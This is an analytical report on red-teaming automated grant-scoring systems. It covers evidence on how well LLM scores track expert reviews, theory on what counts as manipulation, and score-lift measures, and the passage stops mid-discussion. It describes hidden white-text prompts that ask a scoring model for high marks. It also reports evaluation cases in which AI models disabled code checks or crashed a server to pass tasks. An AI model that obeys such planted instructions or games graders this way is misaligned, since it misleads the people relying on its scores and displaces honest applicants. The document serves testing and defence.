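# Adversarial testing of automated grant-scoring systems

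## How funders use automated scores

Governments, charities and foundations award much of their research money through competitions. Researchers submit applications, experts score them against published criteria, and the funder funds those ranked near the top. Some funders now use software for part of the scoring, usually a large language model (LLM), which is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue any text it is given. A grant-scoring system is any software whose score, rank or pass/fail verdict on an application affects who receives money.

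Applicants have an interest in knowing what such a system rewards. In this report, merit means the qualities the funder intended its published criteria to reward. An applicant who raises an application's score without raising its merit has manipulated, or gamed, the system. Adversarial testing means deliberately trying to do this under controlled conditions, before someone does it to win funding. Security researchers call it red-teaming, after the "red team" that plays the enemy in a military exercise. Red-teamers work with the system owner's permission and report what they find.

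Funders face pressure to automate because they receive so many applications. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the umbrella body for Britain's seven research councils, allocates more than £8 billion a year, and applications to it rose by more than 80 per cent in seven years, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* reports that funders in general receive 5, 25 or sometimes more than 100 proposals for every award. Generative AI has probably increased competition by making applications quicker to write, though Salmon (2026) notes in *The challenges of grant assessment reform* that tighter finances and fewer opportunities also increase it.

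### The path of one application

A British research council first checks whether an application is eligible, including whether the applicant works at an organisation that can receive the money and whether the form arrived on time and within the word limit. Ordinary software can do most of these checks. Mistakes are fairly easy to correct, because the rules are explicit and a wrongly excluded applicant can point to them.

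The funder may next do a first sorting, or triage, to remove applications with little chance before asking outside experts to read the rest. Wrongly removing a strong application does much more harm than letting a weak one through, which wastes some reviewers' hours. Nobody reads the removed application again, so the funder never learns of the mistake. The applicant may also be unable to reapply. The Natural Environment Research Council bars uninvited resubmissions, and a critic of that policy warned in Times Higher Education's *Beware 'one strike and you're out' submission rule, UKRI warned* of "single points of failure" in research careers.

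Then the reviewers score what is left. Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, describe how this worked in four UKRI calls from 2023. Usually between two and six academics gave each application a whole-number score from 1 to 6, and applications with low averages went no further. Members of a funding panel saw the reviews, gave each surviving application a preliminary score from 0 to 10, and then met to agree final scores and a ranking. They did so without knowing where the funding line would fall, that is, the score or rank above which applications receive money. (Earlier stages have funding lines of their own, above which an application passes to the next stage.)

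At the reviewing stage, the damage from a bad automated score depends on its share of the average. If software supplies one of three reviewer scores and a manipulation adds a whole point to it, the average rises by a third of a point, which may or may not be enough to move the application above the cutoff. If the software supplies the only score, the application's score rises by the full point.

At the ranking stage, errors matter mostly near the funding line. Because the budget is fixed, if manipulation lifts one application over the line, another falls below it. Funders do not always follow rank order strictly. UKRI's *How we make decisions* allows for a "portfolio" approach, in which the funder spreads awards across subject areas, project lengths and costs, provided that every winner meets the quality threshold.

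A funding round for the UK's AI Security Institute drew more than 300 applications. Over 150 external reviewers cut them to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and the institute chose 20. An applicant who gamed only the first cut would have outlasted nearly three quarters of the applicants but would still have faced a human panel, with about a one in four chance of being funded. The value of a manipulation therefore depends heavily on which stage it works at and who reads the application afterwards.

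Software could in principle be used at any of these points. Francesco Osborne of the Open University won about £200,000 from UKRI for a 12-month project to test four roles for it, according to the university's *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat*. The roles were filtering out low-quality proposals, acting as a third reviewer, combining the human reviews into one opinion, and scoring single criteria such as originality with specialist "agents". Combining reviews may be the hardest role to audit, because the software awards no score of its own but a slanted summary could still influence what the panel discusses.

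### How a language model produces a score

UKRI supplied the applications from three of the four calls as PDFs, which Thelwall and colleagues first converted to the plain text the model needed. They then wrote instructions telling the model to act as an expert reviewer and setting out the scoring criteria and scale. They took the criteria from UKRI's guidance: whether the work is timely, whether it could advance understanding, whether the method suits the objectives, and whether the plan identifies the risks. After the instructions, they added the application text and a request for a score.

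An LLM generates a score as text. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next fragment and, in ordinary use, picks one partly at random, so the same application can get a 4 on one run and a 5 on the next. Thelwall and colleagues used this variation by scoring each application several times, with slightly different wording in the request, and averaging the results. Four scores of 4 and one of 5 average 4.2, which separates that application from one that gets a 4 every time. For their best model, they averaged ten runs.

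A model that receives only the application cannot check its claims against other sources, which matters for manipulation. If an applicant claims that a hospital has agreed to supply data, the model has only that statement as evidence. Human reviewers often cannot check such a claim on the spot either, but some know the hospital, or know the field well enough to find the claim odd.

The model receives the funder's instructions and the applicant's text in one continuous sequence. Developers mark where one ends and the other begins, and train models to respect the marks, but this training sometimes fails. Prompt injection exploits this weakness by placing text in a document so that a language model processing the document treats that text as an instruction. In a grant application, the purpose would be to get a better score. A human reviewer would dismiss or report a sentence ordering full marks,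 but a model might comply.

### How closely the scores follow expert opinion

Thelwall and colleagues provide the best evidence of how useful automated scores are for general research grants when nobody manipulates them. They obtained 2,267 applications from two calls of the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC) and two of the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), along with the individual scores from reviewers and panel members. Because the data were confidential, the team worked in a secure UKRI computing environment without internet access. They could therefore use only small or medium-sized open-weight models, which anyone can download and run offline. They tried six, and the largest version of Google's Gemma 3 did best.

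The measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the same applications. It is 1 when the orders match, 0 when they have no relation and −1 when one reverses the other. Over the four calls, the average correlation of Gemma's ranking was 0.26 with the ranking by mean reviewer score and 0.17 with the ranking by mean panel score.

Those figures are poor, but human reviewers also agree poorly with one another. It seems fairest to check whether the model agrees with each reviewer as well as another reviewer does.

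| Call (applications) | Model with one reviewer | Reviewer with reviewer | Model with one panellist | Panellist with panellist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPSRC 1 (524) | 0.196 | 0.242 | 0.181 | 0.512 |
| EPSRC 2 (709) | 0.198 | 0.301 | 0.193 | 0.488 |
| ESRC 1 (282) | 0.170 | 0.192 | 0.076 | 0.225 |
| ESRC 2 (752) | 0.179 | 0.232 | 0.124 | 0.301 |

The model performs slightly worse than a typical reviewer and much worse than a typical panellist. Panellists may agree with each other partly because, unlike the model, they had read the same reviews before scoring. Thelwall and colleagues calculate that, given a random pair of applications, someone who followed the model would pick the one with the higher average reviewer score between 57 and 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

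The study has several limits, which its authors mostly concede. They had only the "vision" and "approach" sections, so the model had little information about the team and the budget, and the true correlations may be higher. They treated the average human score as the right answer because they had nothing better. The models were also modest by the standards of late 2026. Newer ones might well do better, as evidence from paper review, a different task, suggests. Times Higher Education's *AI article review 'better than humans at their best'* reported that Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard had Anthropic's Claude Opus review 124 scholarly papers, and that former journal editors who compared ten pairs of model and human reviews preferred the model's 87 per cent of the time. Ten pairs is a small sample, though, and editors' liking a model's reviews doesn't show that its scores would track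 merit.

In the grant study, the model's scores were bunched together, which bears directly on gaming. In the first EPSRC call, the reviewers' scores had a standard deviation of 0.82 points, while Gemma's ten-run averages had one of 0.29. If both sets of scores roughly follow a bell curve, a manipulation that adds 0.29 points to an application in the middle of the field would move it past around 70 of the other 523 applications in the reviewers' ranking, but around 180 in the model's. These are rough estimates, and nobody in the study tried to manipulate scores. Still, they suggest that a funder who ranks by model score should worry about gains that look trivial on a six-point scale.

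Funders also cannot use a correlation measured on honest applications to predict how a system will behave under attack. A scorer that agrees well with experts could still raise an application's score because of a single sentence addressed to it, while a mediocre scorer could be hard to manipulate. Thelwall and colleagues mention the risk of applicants "writing their proposals for AI rather than experts" but did not test it.

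### Screening with a human check: the "la Caixa" Foundation

The longest-running case with public figures is that of Spain's "la Caixa" Foundation, which distributes €145 million in research funding a year. *AI-assisted pre-screening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés et al., 2024) describes a pilot in which an algorithm flags immature proposals before peer review and suggests their removal to a human overseer. The foundation trained its model on past applications, so it differs from an LLM that is given a rubric. Science|Business describes it as a statistical check on a proposal's language, and critics object that such a model cannot explain its results.

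*When AI rejects your grant proposal* describes one round in the scheme's third year. The algorithm flagged 122 of 714 applications, about one in six. Two human reviewers checked the flagged applications and reinstated 46. The foundation rejected the other 76 and sent the remaining 638 to specialist reviewers, and 34 of those won funding.

The reviewers therefore overturned 38 per cent of the algorithm's rejections. That doesn't show that the 46 proposals they restored were good. If those proposals had succeeded at the same rate as everything else that went to review, two or three would have won grants, and the real number may have been smaller because the algorithm had ranked them low. But the grants were worth up to €1 million, and without the human check those two or three applicants would have lost them with no trace in the records.

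The two reviewers also see only the proposals that the algorithm flags, so they miss a weak proposal if the applicant has manipulated the algorithm into not flagging it. That proposal goes on to specialist review, where 5 per cent succeed. This failure is tolerable for the foundation because it takes up reviewers' time but diverts money from a better applicant only if the specialists are also misled.

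### Rejection without a human reader: CRANE

CRANE is a British network of cyber security researchers, funded by an EPSRC grant, that distributes some of the money through small competitions. On 15 June 2026 CRANE (2026) published a call for pilot projects of up to nine months, with about £580,000 available. The largest awards were £50,000, with smaller ones of around £20,000 and £10,000. Each member could lead only one proposal. Applicants had until 31 July to submit between 1,500 and 4,000 words, depending on the size of the award. CRANE listed seven criteria, including novelty, deliverability and value for money.

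The call document described a conventional process in which a college of reviewers from the membership would assess the proposals and an award panel would rank them, with results by 11 September. A short passage on AI permitted applicants to use it in writing and stated that CRANE "may use AI tools in initial assessment of proposals". Reviewers would remain accountable for their reviews, and the panel would make the final ranking decisions.

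On 25 September Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that an AI tool had rejected half of the applications before any person saw them. Academics were dismayed. The notice had not prepared them for this, because reviewers' accountability for their reviews and a panel's final ranking do little for an applicant whose proposal is rejected before reaching either. On 5 October Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (2026) reported that CRANE would redo the process and reassess all the applications. By then the earliest start date for projects had arrived. In early December CRANE's *Calls and Funding* page listed the call as closed and mentioned neither the triage nor the reassessment.

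No report has surfaced of an applicant manipulating CRANE's tool. The complaint was about the lack of a human reader. The available evidence does not show whether CRANE tested the tool adequately, because neither its call document nor its calls page describes the tool, its instructions or any prior trial. The case does show that an automated verdict decided the outcome of real applications in a UKRI-funded competition, at least until the backlash.

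CRANE's choice was less odd than the reaction suggests. Thelwall and colleagues, who are cautious about AI in funding decisions, name small grants as a possible exception because the experts' time can cost too much relative to the award. But the call invited work on securing AI systems "against manipulation and unsafe behaviour" and on automation bias, the tendency of people to defer to a machine's output, so many of the applicants could presumably have probed the triage tool for weaknesses better than whoever set it up.

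If the reviewers doing the reassessment don't know which applications the tool rejected, comparing their scores with its decisions could show how many good proposals it rejected and how many weak ones it kept. Reviewing only the rejected half would have missed the weak proposals it kept.

### UKRI's measures and its retrospective trial

UKRI had moved more slowly than the network it supports. In September 2026 it announced eight measures, to start from October, as part of a plan to cut grant processing times by at least half by 2031. Several do not involve AI. UKRI will limit the number of applications to some calls, make fewer and larger awards in priority areas, and extend distributed peer review, in which applicants to a call review one another's proposals. Its staff will test doing a first triage themselves, which will include rejecting some applications outright. UKRI will also add in-person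 checks, such as interviews, for higher-risk awards. These should make some kinds of gaming less effective, because applicants will have to defend their text aloud.

The eighth measure is AI-assisted assessment, which UKRI promises to begin with a retrospective trial. UKRI and the UK Metascience Unit, a government-backed team that runs experiments on how science works, will compare what AI would have concluded about past applications with the decisions people made. *Improving the funding service* says UKRI will introduce some measures only as it learns what works, and will state in each funding opportunity how it will assess applications. No results from the trial were found as of early December.

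Beyond this trial, the Metascience Unit's co-head, Ben Steyn, plans a "basket of indicators" that would use AI to measure qualities such as novelty, rigour and impact, according to Research Agenda's *The metascience unit sets out its thinking on AI-powered research evaluation* (2026). If funders rely on these indicators to award grants, applicants will be able to tailor their proposals to score well on each one.

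A retrospective trial is a sensible place to start because nobody's grant depends on the outcome and UKRI can run it on thousands of old applications at little cost. But applicants wrote those applications for human reviewers. If the AI's verdicts closely match the old decisions, UKRI will know how the system treats text whose authors had no reason to tailor it to an AI. Applicants will have that reason once a funder announces that it will use the system on live applications.

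## Which changes to an application count as manipulation

Applicants revise their text for many reasons, and a revision that raises the score may be just what the funder hoped for. Anyone testing a grant-scoring system therefore needs a rule that separates manipulation from good drafting. Let x stand for an application, m(x) for its merit and s(x) for its score, averaged over repeated runs. A change t turns x into a new version, t(x). The change is a manipulation if someone makes it in order to raise the score and

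m(t(x)) = m(x), while s(t(x)) > s(x).

A change that raises the score but lowers the application's merit also counts as manipulation. For example, an applicant might delete an honest paragraph on risks because the software lowers the score for it. Under criteria like UKRI's, that deletion makes the application worse.

Real revisions usually combine changes that improve the proposal with changes that only make it sound better. An applicant might add a proper sample-size calculation along with inflated claims about economic growth, and the score goes up. Someone who sees only the final text can't tell how much each change contributed, but a tester can make the two changes separately and score each version.

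### Improvement, clarity, fraud and error

An honest improvement changes the proposed research itself. If an applicant adds a control group and intends to run it, the proposal has more merit and should score higher.

Clearer presentation is harder to classify. An application may describe a sound sampling plan in a paragraph about staffing, where people and software both overlook it. Moving the plan to the methods section raises the score without changing the research, so the current definition would count the move as manipulation. No funder would object to it, though, because it helps the reader see merit that was already there. If the applicant did the same with a bad sampling plan, the flaw would be easier to spot and the score should fall. An empty boast could raise the score of both applications. The definition should therefore count a change as manipulation only if it raises the score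 by some means other than giving better evidence of the application's existing merit. Testers can check this by making the same kind of change to a strong application and a weak one. If the weak one's score rises as much, greater clarity probably doesn't explain the gain.

The economists Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser (2024), in *Designing Scientific Grants*, similarly separate researchers' effort to improve a proposal's intrinsic quality from their effort to make it persuasive, and use "falsification" for work that only makes a proposal look stronger than it is. They also report a complication from a model by Perez-Richet and Skreta. If people with better ideas find it easier to write a brilliant proposal, a funder can learn something about who has them even from empty polish. Generative AI has probably narrowed that advantage, and Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review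 really measures*, expect panels to rely more on preliminary data and established collaborations as polished prose becomes less informative.

Fraud involves lying about facts, such as claiming that a hospital has agreed to supply data when it has not. Such a lie raises the score without changing the application's merit, so it fits the formula, but it is better treated separately because it can fool human reviewers just as easily. No repair to the scoring software would solve the problem; someone has to check the claim, for example by calling the hospital. Funders also already have rules against fraud. Forte's *The use of AI tools*, guidance from a Swedish research funder, bars "false, manipulated, or otherwise incorrect information" and makes applicants responsible for ensuring that they can carry out the research as described. A test that mixed invented facts with other changes would not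 show whether a weakness lay in the software or in the whole review process.

A model can also overrate an application that nobody altered to raise its score. For example, converting a PDF to plain text might drop a table showing that the budget doesn't add up. The high score is then an error that the applicant didn't try to cause. If another applicant learns of the fault and puts a weak budget in a table to hide it from the model, that is manipulation, even though it exploits the same weakness.

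### When a scoring rule rewards gaming

The theory of strategic classification deals with people who change the information a decision rule uses in order to get a better decision. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, modelled this as a game between two players, "Jury" and "Contestant". Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant then alters his features if acceptance is worth more to him than the effort or expense of altering them. Jury wants its decisions to be correct for Contestant's original features.

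In their example, a school notices that pupils from homes with many books do well, and starts to admit on that basis. Parents can respond by filling an attic with books that nobody reads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the school ideally wants children from homes with at least 100 books, and that any family would buy up to 40 more to secure a place. If the school publishes a bar of 100, families with 60 books get in. If it publishes a bar of 140, only families who started with at least 100 can reach it, so the school admits the children it wanted. But families with between 100 and 139 books must now buy more just to keep their places. A funder that raised its funding line because it assumed everyone pads their applications would put applicants who don't pad in the same position.

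Hardt and colleagues describe gaming as using methods that, "while not dishonest or against the rules", bring an unintended advantage. This separates gaming from fraud, but it makes the label depend on the funder's rules. If a funder bans a trick, using it becomes misconduct rather than gaming, even though the software responds to it in the same way. A definition based on merit doesn't change with the rules, so it suits a tester who wants to know how the software behaves.

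A larger limitation of the model for grants is that it assumes true outcomes do not change when people change their features. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) identifies this as one of the theory's key assumptions. The assumption holds for buying books for the attic, but adding a control group makes the project better. If funders treated every response to their criteria as gaming, they would be trying to suppress the improvements that the criteria are supposed to encourage.

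The model in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) allows for both kinds of response. A person divides a fixed budget of effort among several actions. The evaluator sees only the features those actions produce and decides how to turn them into a score.

Suppose that an applicant has ten hours left and that the software scores two criteria, approach and impact, out of 100. An hour of work on the study design adds 2 points to each. An hour spent writing unsupported claims about impact adds 3 points to impact and nothing to approach. If the funder counts only impact, ten hours of claims add 30 points and ten hours of design work add 20, so an applicant who cares only about the score writes claims. If the two criteria count equally, the claims add only 15 points to the overall score, while the design work still adds 20. Improving the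 design earns more points whenever impact carries less than two-thirds of the weight. The funder can therefore get a better project from this applicant by changing the weights.

Suppose that instead of padding impact claims, the applicant can use a trick that adds 3 points an hour to both criteria, as an instruction telling the model to award high marks might. The trick gains 30 points whatever the weights, and forty minutes of it can replace an hour of design work without lowering either score. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that when an applicant can swap good effort for less bad effort without losing on any feature, no rule that rewards higher feature values can induce the good effort. They also prove that when no such swap exists, a weighted sum of the features can induce it, given the right weights. So a funder may be able to handle padded impact claims by rebalancing its criteria, but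 it has to stop a trick that raises every score from working or make it take much more effort.

A scoring rule that balances several measures can still favour real work, even when each measure has a shortcut that raises it faster. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's example, a student can study, cheat on a test or copy homework. An hour of studying adds 2 to both the test and homework marks, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test mark, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework mark. Matching one hour of study would take 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in total, so a teacher who balances the two marks can make studying the best choice.

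These models assume that people know the rule, but applicants often have to guess how the software works. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) studies people who may not fully understand the rule or what causes what. Such people may spend effort on a trick that does nothing. Funders still have reasons not to rely on secrecy. Hardt and colleagues point out that outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions, and Kleinberg and Raghavan note that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works.

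### Why the distinction needs a causal claim

Kleinberg and Raghavan also assume that the evaluator knows which actions improve a person's true quality. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, argue that this knowledge is causal and that correlations in past data cannot replace it. In their terms, a person improves if her response to the rule raises her true quality, and games if it changes the prediction but not her quality. Distinguishing the two requires answering a counterfactual question about what her quality would have been if she had changed these features, given what they were before.

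Their example is a software company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. Contributing may make people better engineers, in which case an applicant who starts contributing has improved, or good engineers may just tend to contribute, in which case she has only copied their habits. The company's records could look the same either way.

Suppose funded projects that named a data manager in the application turned out well, and a scoring system trained on those awards now gives higher scores to applications that name one. If data managers prevent the errors that ruin studies, a new applicant who adds one has improved the application. But if well-organised teams just happened to list them, the applicant has only raised the score. Nobody can tell which is true by examining the scoring system, because the answer depends on how data managers affect studies.

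Whether a scoring rule encourages improvement or manipulation depends as much on how hard each way of raising the score is as on what the rule rewards. Checking that the system scores features that cause merit is therefore not enough. Miller and colleagues show that a rule based entirely on a non-causal feature can still lead people to improve, if the easiest way to change that feature is to improve the underlying quality. Letters of support from partner organisations, for example, don't make a project good, but rewarding them may improve projects if genuine letters are hard to get without developing the project with the partners. If a template is enough to produce a letter, the rule rewards applicants who have one.

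Miller and colleagues also prove that designing a rule to encourage improvement is at least as hard as discovering the causal structure behind the features. This is an obstacle to building an ungameable assessment from historical data. A tester's job is easier because it requires only one causal claim about one deliberate change.

### Hard cases

A hidden instruction to the scoring model, such as white text on a white background, clearly meets the definition of manipulation. It adds nothing to the research, gives an honest reader no information, and can be added by a weak applicant as easily as by a strong one.

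The Netherlands Organisation for Scientific Research (NWO) banned such hidden prompts from applications in 2026, according to Erasmus Magazine's *NWO bans secret AI prompts in grant applications*. A hidden prompt has no effect on a person, and NWO had already forbidden its reviewers to use generative AI. NWO's spokesperson said the ban was introduced because an external reviewer might use an AI tool anyway, and added that NWO might explore AI in the review process in the future. The same guideline requires reviewers to confirm formally that they have not used AI. NWO does not check this with detection software, which it considers unreliable.

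An applicant could argue with some force that a reviewer who secretly gives the application to a chatbot has broken the rules first, but a hidden request for praise only biases that unfair review in the applicant's favour. An instruction that only made the chatbot reveal that it was being used, like those some conference organisers have planted to catch reviewers, would not change the score and so would not be manipulation. NWO's ban, as reported, makes no exception for such instructions. Because it covers a technique, whatever its effect, it is much easier to apply than a rule about merit. An officer can search a file for invisible text without judging the science.

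Echoing the call's keywords is harder to classify, because whether it counts as manipulation depends on the application. If a call asks for work on antimicrobial resistance and a relevant proposal uses "drug-resistant infections" throughout, switching to the funder's phrase helps any reader match the proposal to the call. But adding that phrase to a proposal about the durability of dental implants is manipulation. A tester who adds keywords only to proposals that fit the call cannot tell whether the system assesses relevance or just counts words.

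Applicants may also avoid words that they know a screener rejects. Suppose the software turns away anything containing "pilot", because the funder does not support pilot studies, and an applicant with a full-scale study of airline pilots writes "aircrew" instead. The score rises although the project's merit is unchanged, but the earlier rejection was a mistake and the new wording gives a more accurate picture of the project. Under the rider about clarity, this isn't manipulation. An applicant who really is proposing a pilot study and calls it a "first-phase investigation" has concealed something the criteria exclude, which is manipulation and may be close to fraud. Both edits reveal that the software reacts to a word, so the tester should record that fault even where the applicant deserves no blame. Miller and colleagues observe that calling something "gaming" often carries a moral judgement,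 usually from the standpoint of whoever operates the system.

Applicants can also drop the research along with the word. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks's worry that, because a child-welfare risk tool counted a family's use of public services, families might avoid food stamps or public housing so as not to look risky. Nobody would naturally call that gaming, but the rule has still done harm. If researchers abandon a worthwhile subject because a screener penalizes its vocabulary, a test that compares two versions of one application will miss it.

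Whether AI polishing by a non-native speaker counts as manipulation depends largely on the funder's rules. *National Science Centre's guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI* (2025), from the Polish research funder NCN, treats translation and proofreading as acceptable uses. UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* tells assessors not to consider or speculate about whether an applicant used generative AI. If fluency is not a criterion, a system that marks down clumsy English is making an error. The fair benchmark is the score that the same content would get in plain, competent prose. Polishing that raises the score to that level corrects the error, but any further gain from a confident tone is manipulation if the applicant sought it.

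The same edit can count differently elsewhere. The Lorentz Center, which hosts scientific workshops, explains in *Research integrity and the use of Generative AI for writing your proposal* that it prefers applicants' own words because it wants to know what motivates them. The writing is therefore part of the evidence, and enthusiasm added by AI could make an indifferent organiser look keen.

An edit is classified the same way whether the applicant made it or paid a grant writer to make it. *How to (not) use AI in grant proposal writing*, a guide from the Dutch government agency RVO, treats using a grant consultant as normal. For a single application, a good consultant may find a hole in the design (improvement), move the best material to the front (clarity) and inflate the benefits (manipulation). Payment does matter for fairness. Carnehl and colleagues note, citing Perez-Richet and Skreta,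 that schemes open to falsification can give unfair advantages to applicants who are better able to game them, and money is one way to get that ability.

Inflated impact claims are the closest to fraud. "This may inform treatment guidelines" and "this will transform treatment worldwide" can describe the same study. The stronger sentence is a forecast, so nobody can prove it false at submission, and an ambitious applicant may believe it. It counts as manipulation when the applicant has added no evidence, plan or partner that makes the greater impact more likely. People fall for such claims too, so a tester who finds that they raise a model's score would want to know how human reviewers respond before blaming the software.

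Splitting one project into several applications shows that the formula is too narrow. Suppose the whole project has a 20 per cent chance of funding, and that each of three parts would have the same chance, independently of the others. Splitting raises the applicant's chance of winning something from 20 to 49 per cent, although no application's score has gone up. The tester therefore has to compare awards, or expected money, instead of scores. Some projects divide into studies that stand on their own, and funders may prefer them that way. Where the parts make sense only together, splitting just gives the applicant more chances to win. CRANE's rule that each member could lead only one proposal limits this, unless colleagues agree to lead the other parts. Carnehl and colleagues report that applicants for some European Research Council grants who fail early in the evaluation cannot reapply to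 the same scheme for two years.

### Grader gaming and the spirit of a task

People who test AI systems have met a similar problem, with the AI model in the applicant's place. Hamin and Edelman, writing in November 2025 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, use the term "grader gaming" for cases where a model exploits a gap in an automated scoring system to score highly without fulfilling the "spirit" of the task. They searched the centre's records of past evaluations for examples. In at least 0.2 per cent of the records for a set of programming problems, models had disabled the checks that were supposed to show whether their code worked. In at least 4.8 per cent of the records for an internal set of security tasks, models had succeeded by flooding a server with requests until it crashed, instead of exploiting the vulnerability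 that the task was about.

In Hamin and Edelman's account, the "spirit" of a task plays the same role as merit in the definition of manipulation. They do not require intent to deceive, which is sensible because we can say little about what a language model intends. They care about whether the score still measures what it should.

Their cases are much easier to judge, however, because an engineer can see from the record that the server crashed and the vulnerability was not exploited. Funders have no record of how an applicant arrived at a paragraph, and the spirit of a criterion such as "potential for transformative impact" is more open to argument than that of "exploit this vulnerability". Hamin and Edelman recommend closing loopholes and stating clear rules in the task itself, and funders can do some of this too. If a funder says that the impact score depends on a credible route to use,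 not on the number of beneficiaries claimed, a tester has a much firmer basis for calling an inflated number manipulation.

### If nobody can observe merit

Sceptics can object that the whole definition rests on a quantity nobody can measure. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A change is a manipulation only if it does not raise merit.
2. To show this, someone must know the merit of the application both before and after the change.
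3. Nobody can observe merit directly.
4. Expert judgement, the usual substitute, is too inconsistent to reveal it.
5. So nobody can show that a change is a manipulation.

Premise 1 follows from the definition, and premise 3 is hard to deny because the research has not happened when the funder decides. Carnehl and colleagues model the funder as seeing only a noisy signal of a project's merit, which the applicant knows privately. Even this may overestimate what applicants know, since they are often wrong about their own projects. Waiting for results would be of limited help, because rejected projects may never take place and success partly reflects the funding itself. Trattner and LaRosa cite a 2018 study of Dutch early-career grants by Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, who compared applicants just above and just below a funding threshold. The two groups had nearly identical review scores, but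 the narrow winners received more than twice as much later funding over the next eight years. The study did not find that research achievements made possible by the first grant explained the gap.

Good evidence also supports premise 4. In Thelwall and colleagues' data, UKRI's reviewers agreed only weakly with one another. Carnehl and colleagues reproduce figures for applications to the Research Council of Norway, where agreement ranged from about 0.25 to 0.5 depending on the field, on a measure that equals 1 when reviewers always agree.

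The argument fails at premise 2. A tester needs to know only that two versions have the same merit, and one can know that two quantities are equal without knowing what either is. If a tester adds a hidden instruction to an application without changing a word about the research, funding either version would pay for the same people to do the same experiments with the same equipment. One reviewer may think the project deserves a 3 and another a 5, but neither has any reason to score the two versions differently, so their disagreement does not affect the comparison. This also supplies the causal claim that Miller and colleagues require, because the tester makes the change and can choose one that cannot affect the research.

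The strength of this reply depends on the change. It is close to conclusive for invisible text, file properties and reordered headings. It is fairly good for swapped synonyms, though in a technical field two apparent synonyms can differ in ways that matter. It is weaker for a new paragraph on impact, which might contain a useful idea that the tester failed to notice, or show an understanding of users that was missing from the original. The tester then has to ask experts, perhaps by having them compare versions without knowing which is which, so the test again depends on people whose judgments are inconsistent. If they see no difference between two versions, there may be none, or there may be a small one that they are too unreliable to detect.

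Experts also sometimes disagree about what a criterion is for. Some panellists think preliminary data show that a project is feasible. Trattner and LaRosa stress that such data also show who had money earlier, since a team working on a little-studied language may have to spend its first year creating the dataset that an English-language team takes for granted. Whether adding preliminary data raises merit depends on which of these the funder means to reward. A tester can state one interpretation of the criterion and test against it, but the result will hold only for that interpretation.

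The testing method leaves a further gap because changes that obviously preserve merit tend to be superficial. An applicant with a year to prepare can choose the whole project to suit the scorer, for example by picking a fashionable topic, a safe research method, or a partner whose name seems to raise the score. The resulting application has no original version to compare it with. Calling it gamed would require comparing the merit of two different projects, and premise 2 is true of that comparison.

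The reply also doesn't justify accusing an applicant of manipulation. A tester has both versions of an application and knows why they differ, but a funder sees only the submitted version and doesn't know the applicant's reasons. A paragraph that looks like padding may have been there since the first draft. Hidden instructions are the exception, because it is hard to think of an innocent reason to write instructions to a funder's software in white text.

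## Measuring how far a score can be gamed

If two versions of an application have the same merit, a consistent difference between their scores suggests a weakness in the scoring system. The size of that weakness is harder to express, because funders care more about awards than points, and a gain of 0.3 points might change no awards or might move an application from the middle of the field to the top.

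### Score lift in essay marking

Organisations that mark exam essays by software faced this problem long before funders did. In *Managing What We Can Measure*, Higgins and Heilman (2014) set out to quantify how susceptible automated markers were to gaming. That year they also filed a patent with three colleagues for Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation. The patent, *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines* (Higgins, Bejar and colleagues, 2019), explains that developers typically judged an essay marker by how well its scores agreed with human ones. The inventors wanted a second check, because a marker could agree well with humans and still reward tricks that added nothing to an essay's content.

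One procedure starts with real answers to an exam question. The tester has the software score them, alters every answer by the same rule, and has the software score them again. The difference between the two average scores is called "score lift". The original tests used three crude rules: repeat the whole essay, add words copied from the exam question, or add words from a list of academic vocabulary. The testers tried these separately and together, in different amounts, on three automated essay markers and ten exam questions.

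One of the markers was much easier to game than the others. On four of the ten questions, the best combination of tricks raised its average score by more than a point. Repeating each essay two extra times raised its scores by only 0.18 points on average, so a tester who tried only that trick would have thought the marker fairly safe. All three markers gave some credit for words copied from the question.

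A modern language model probably wouldn't give an application a higher score for containing the same text three times. The procedure still applies, because it only requires altering a text and scoring it again.

### Four measures

Suppose a tester has N applications, x₁ to x_N, and applies the same manipulation t to each. As before, s is an application's score averaged over repeated runs. Let c be the funding line. The tester can report the result in four ways.

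| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Mean score gain | G = (1/N) Σ [s(t(xᵢ)) − s(xᵢ)] |
| Gain in standard deviations | g = G ÷ (standard deviation of the original scores) |
| Share lifted over the line | L = (number of applications with s(xᵢ) < c ≤ s(t(xᵢ))) ÷ N |
| Honest awards displaced | D = H₀ − H₁ |

In the last row, H₀ is the number of awards honest applicants would win if nobody manipulated, and H₁ is the number they win when the other applicants do.

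The mean score gain, which is the same as score lift, is the simplest measure, but very different patterns can produce the same average. A gain of 0.3 could mean that every application rose by 0.3 points, or that one in ten rose by 3 and the rest did not move. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) show how much this can matter in recruitment. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, they had language models rank pools of ten invented résumés for an IT support job, then added a sentence of praise to one résumé and had the models rank the pool again. They reported the average number of places gained and the success rate, meaning how often the résumé moved up at all.

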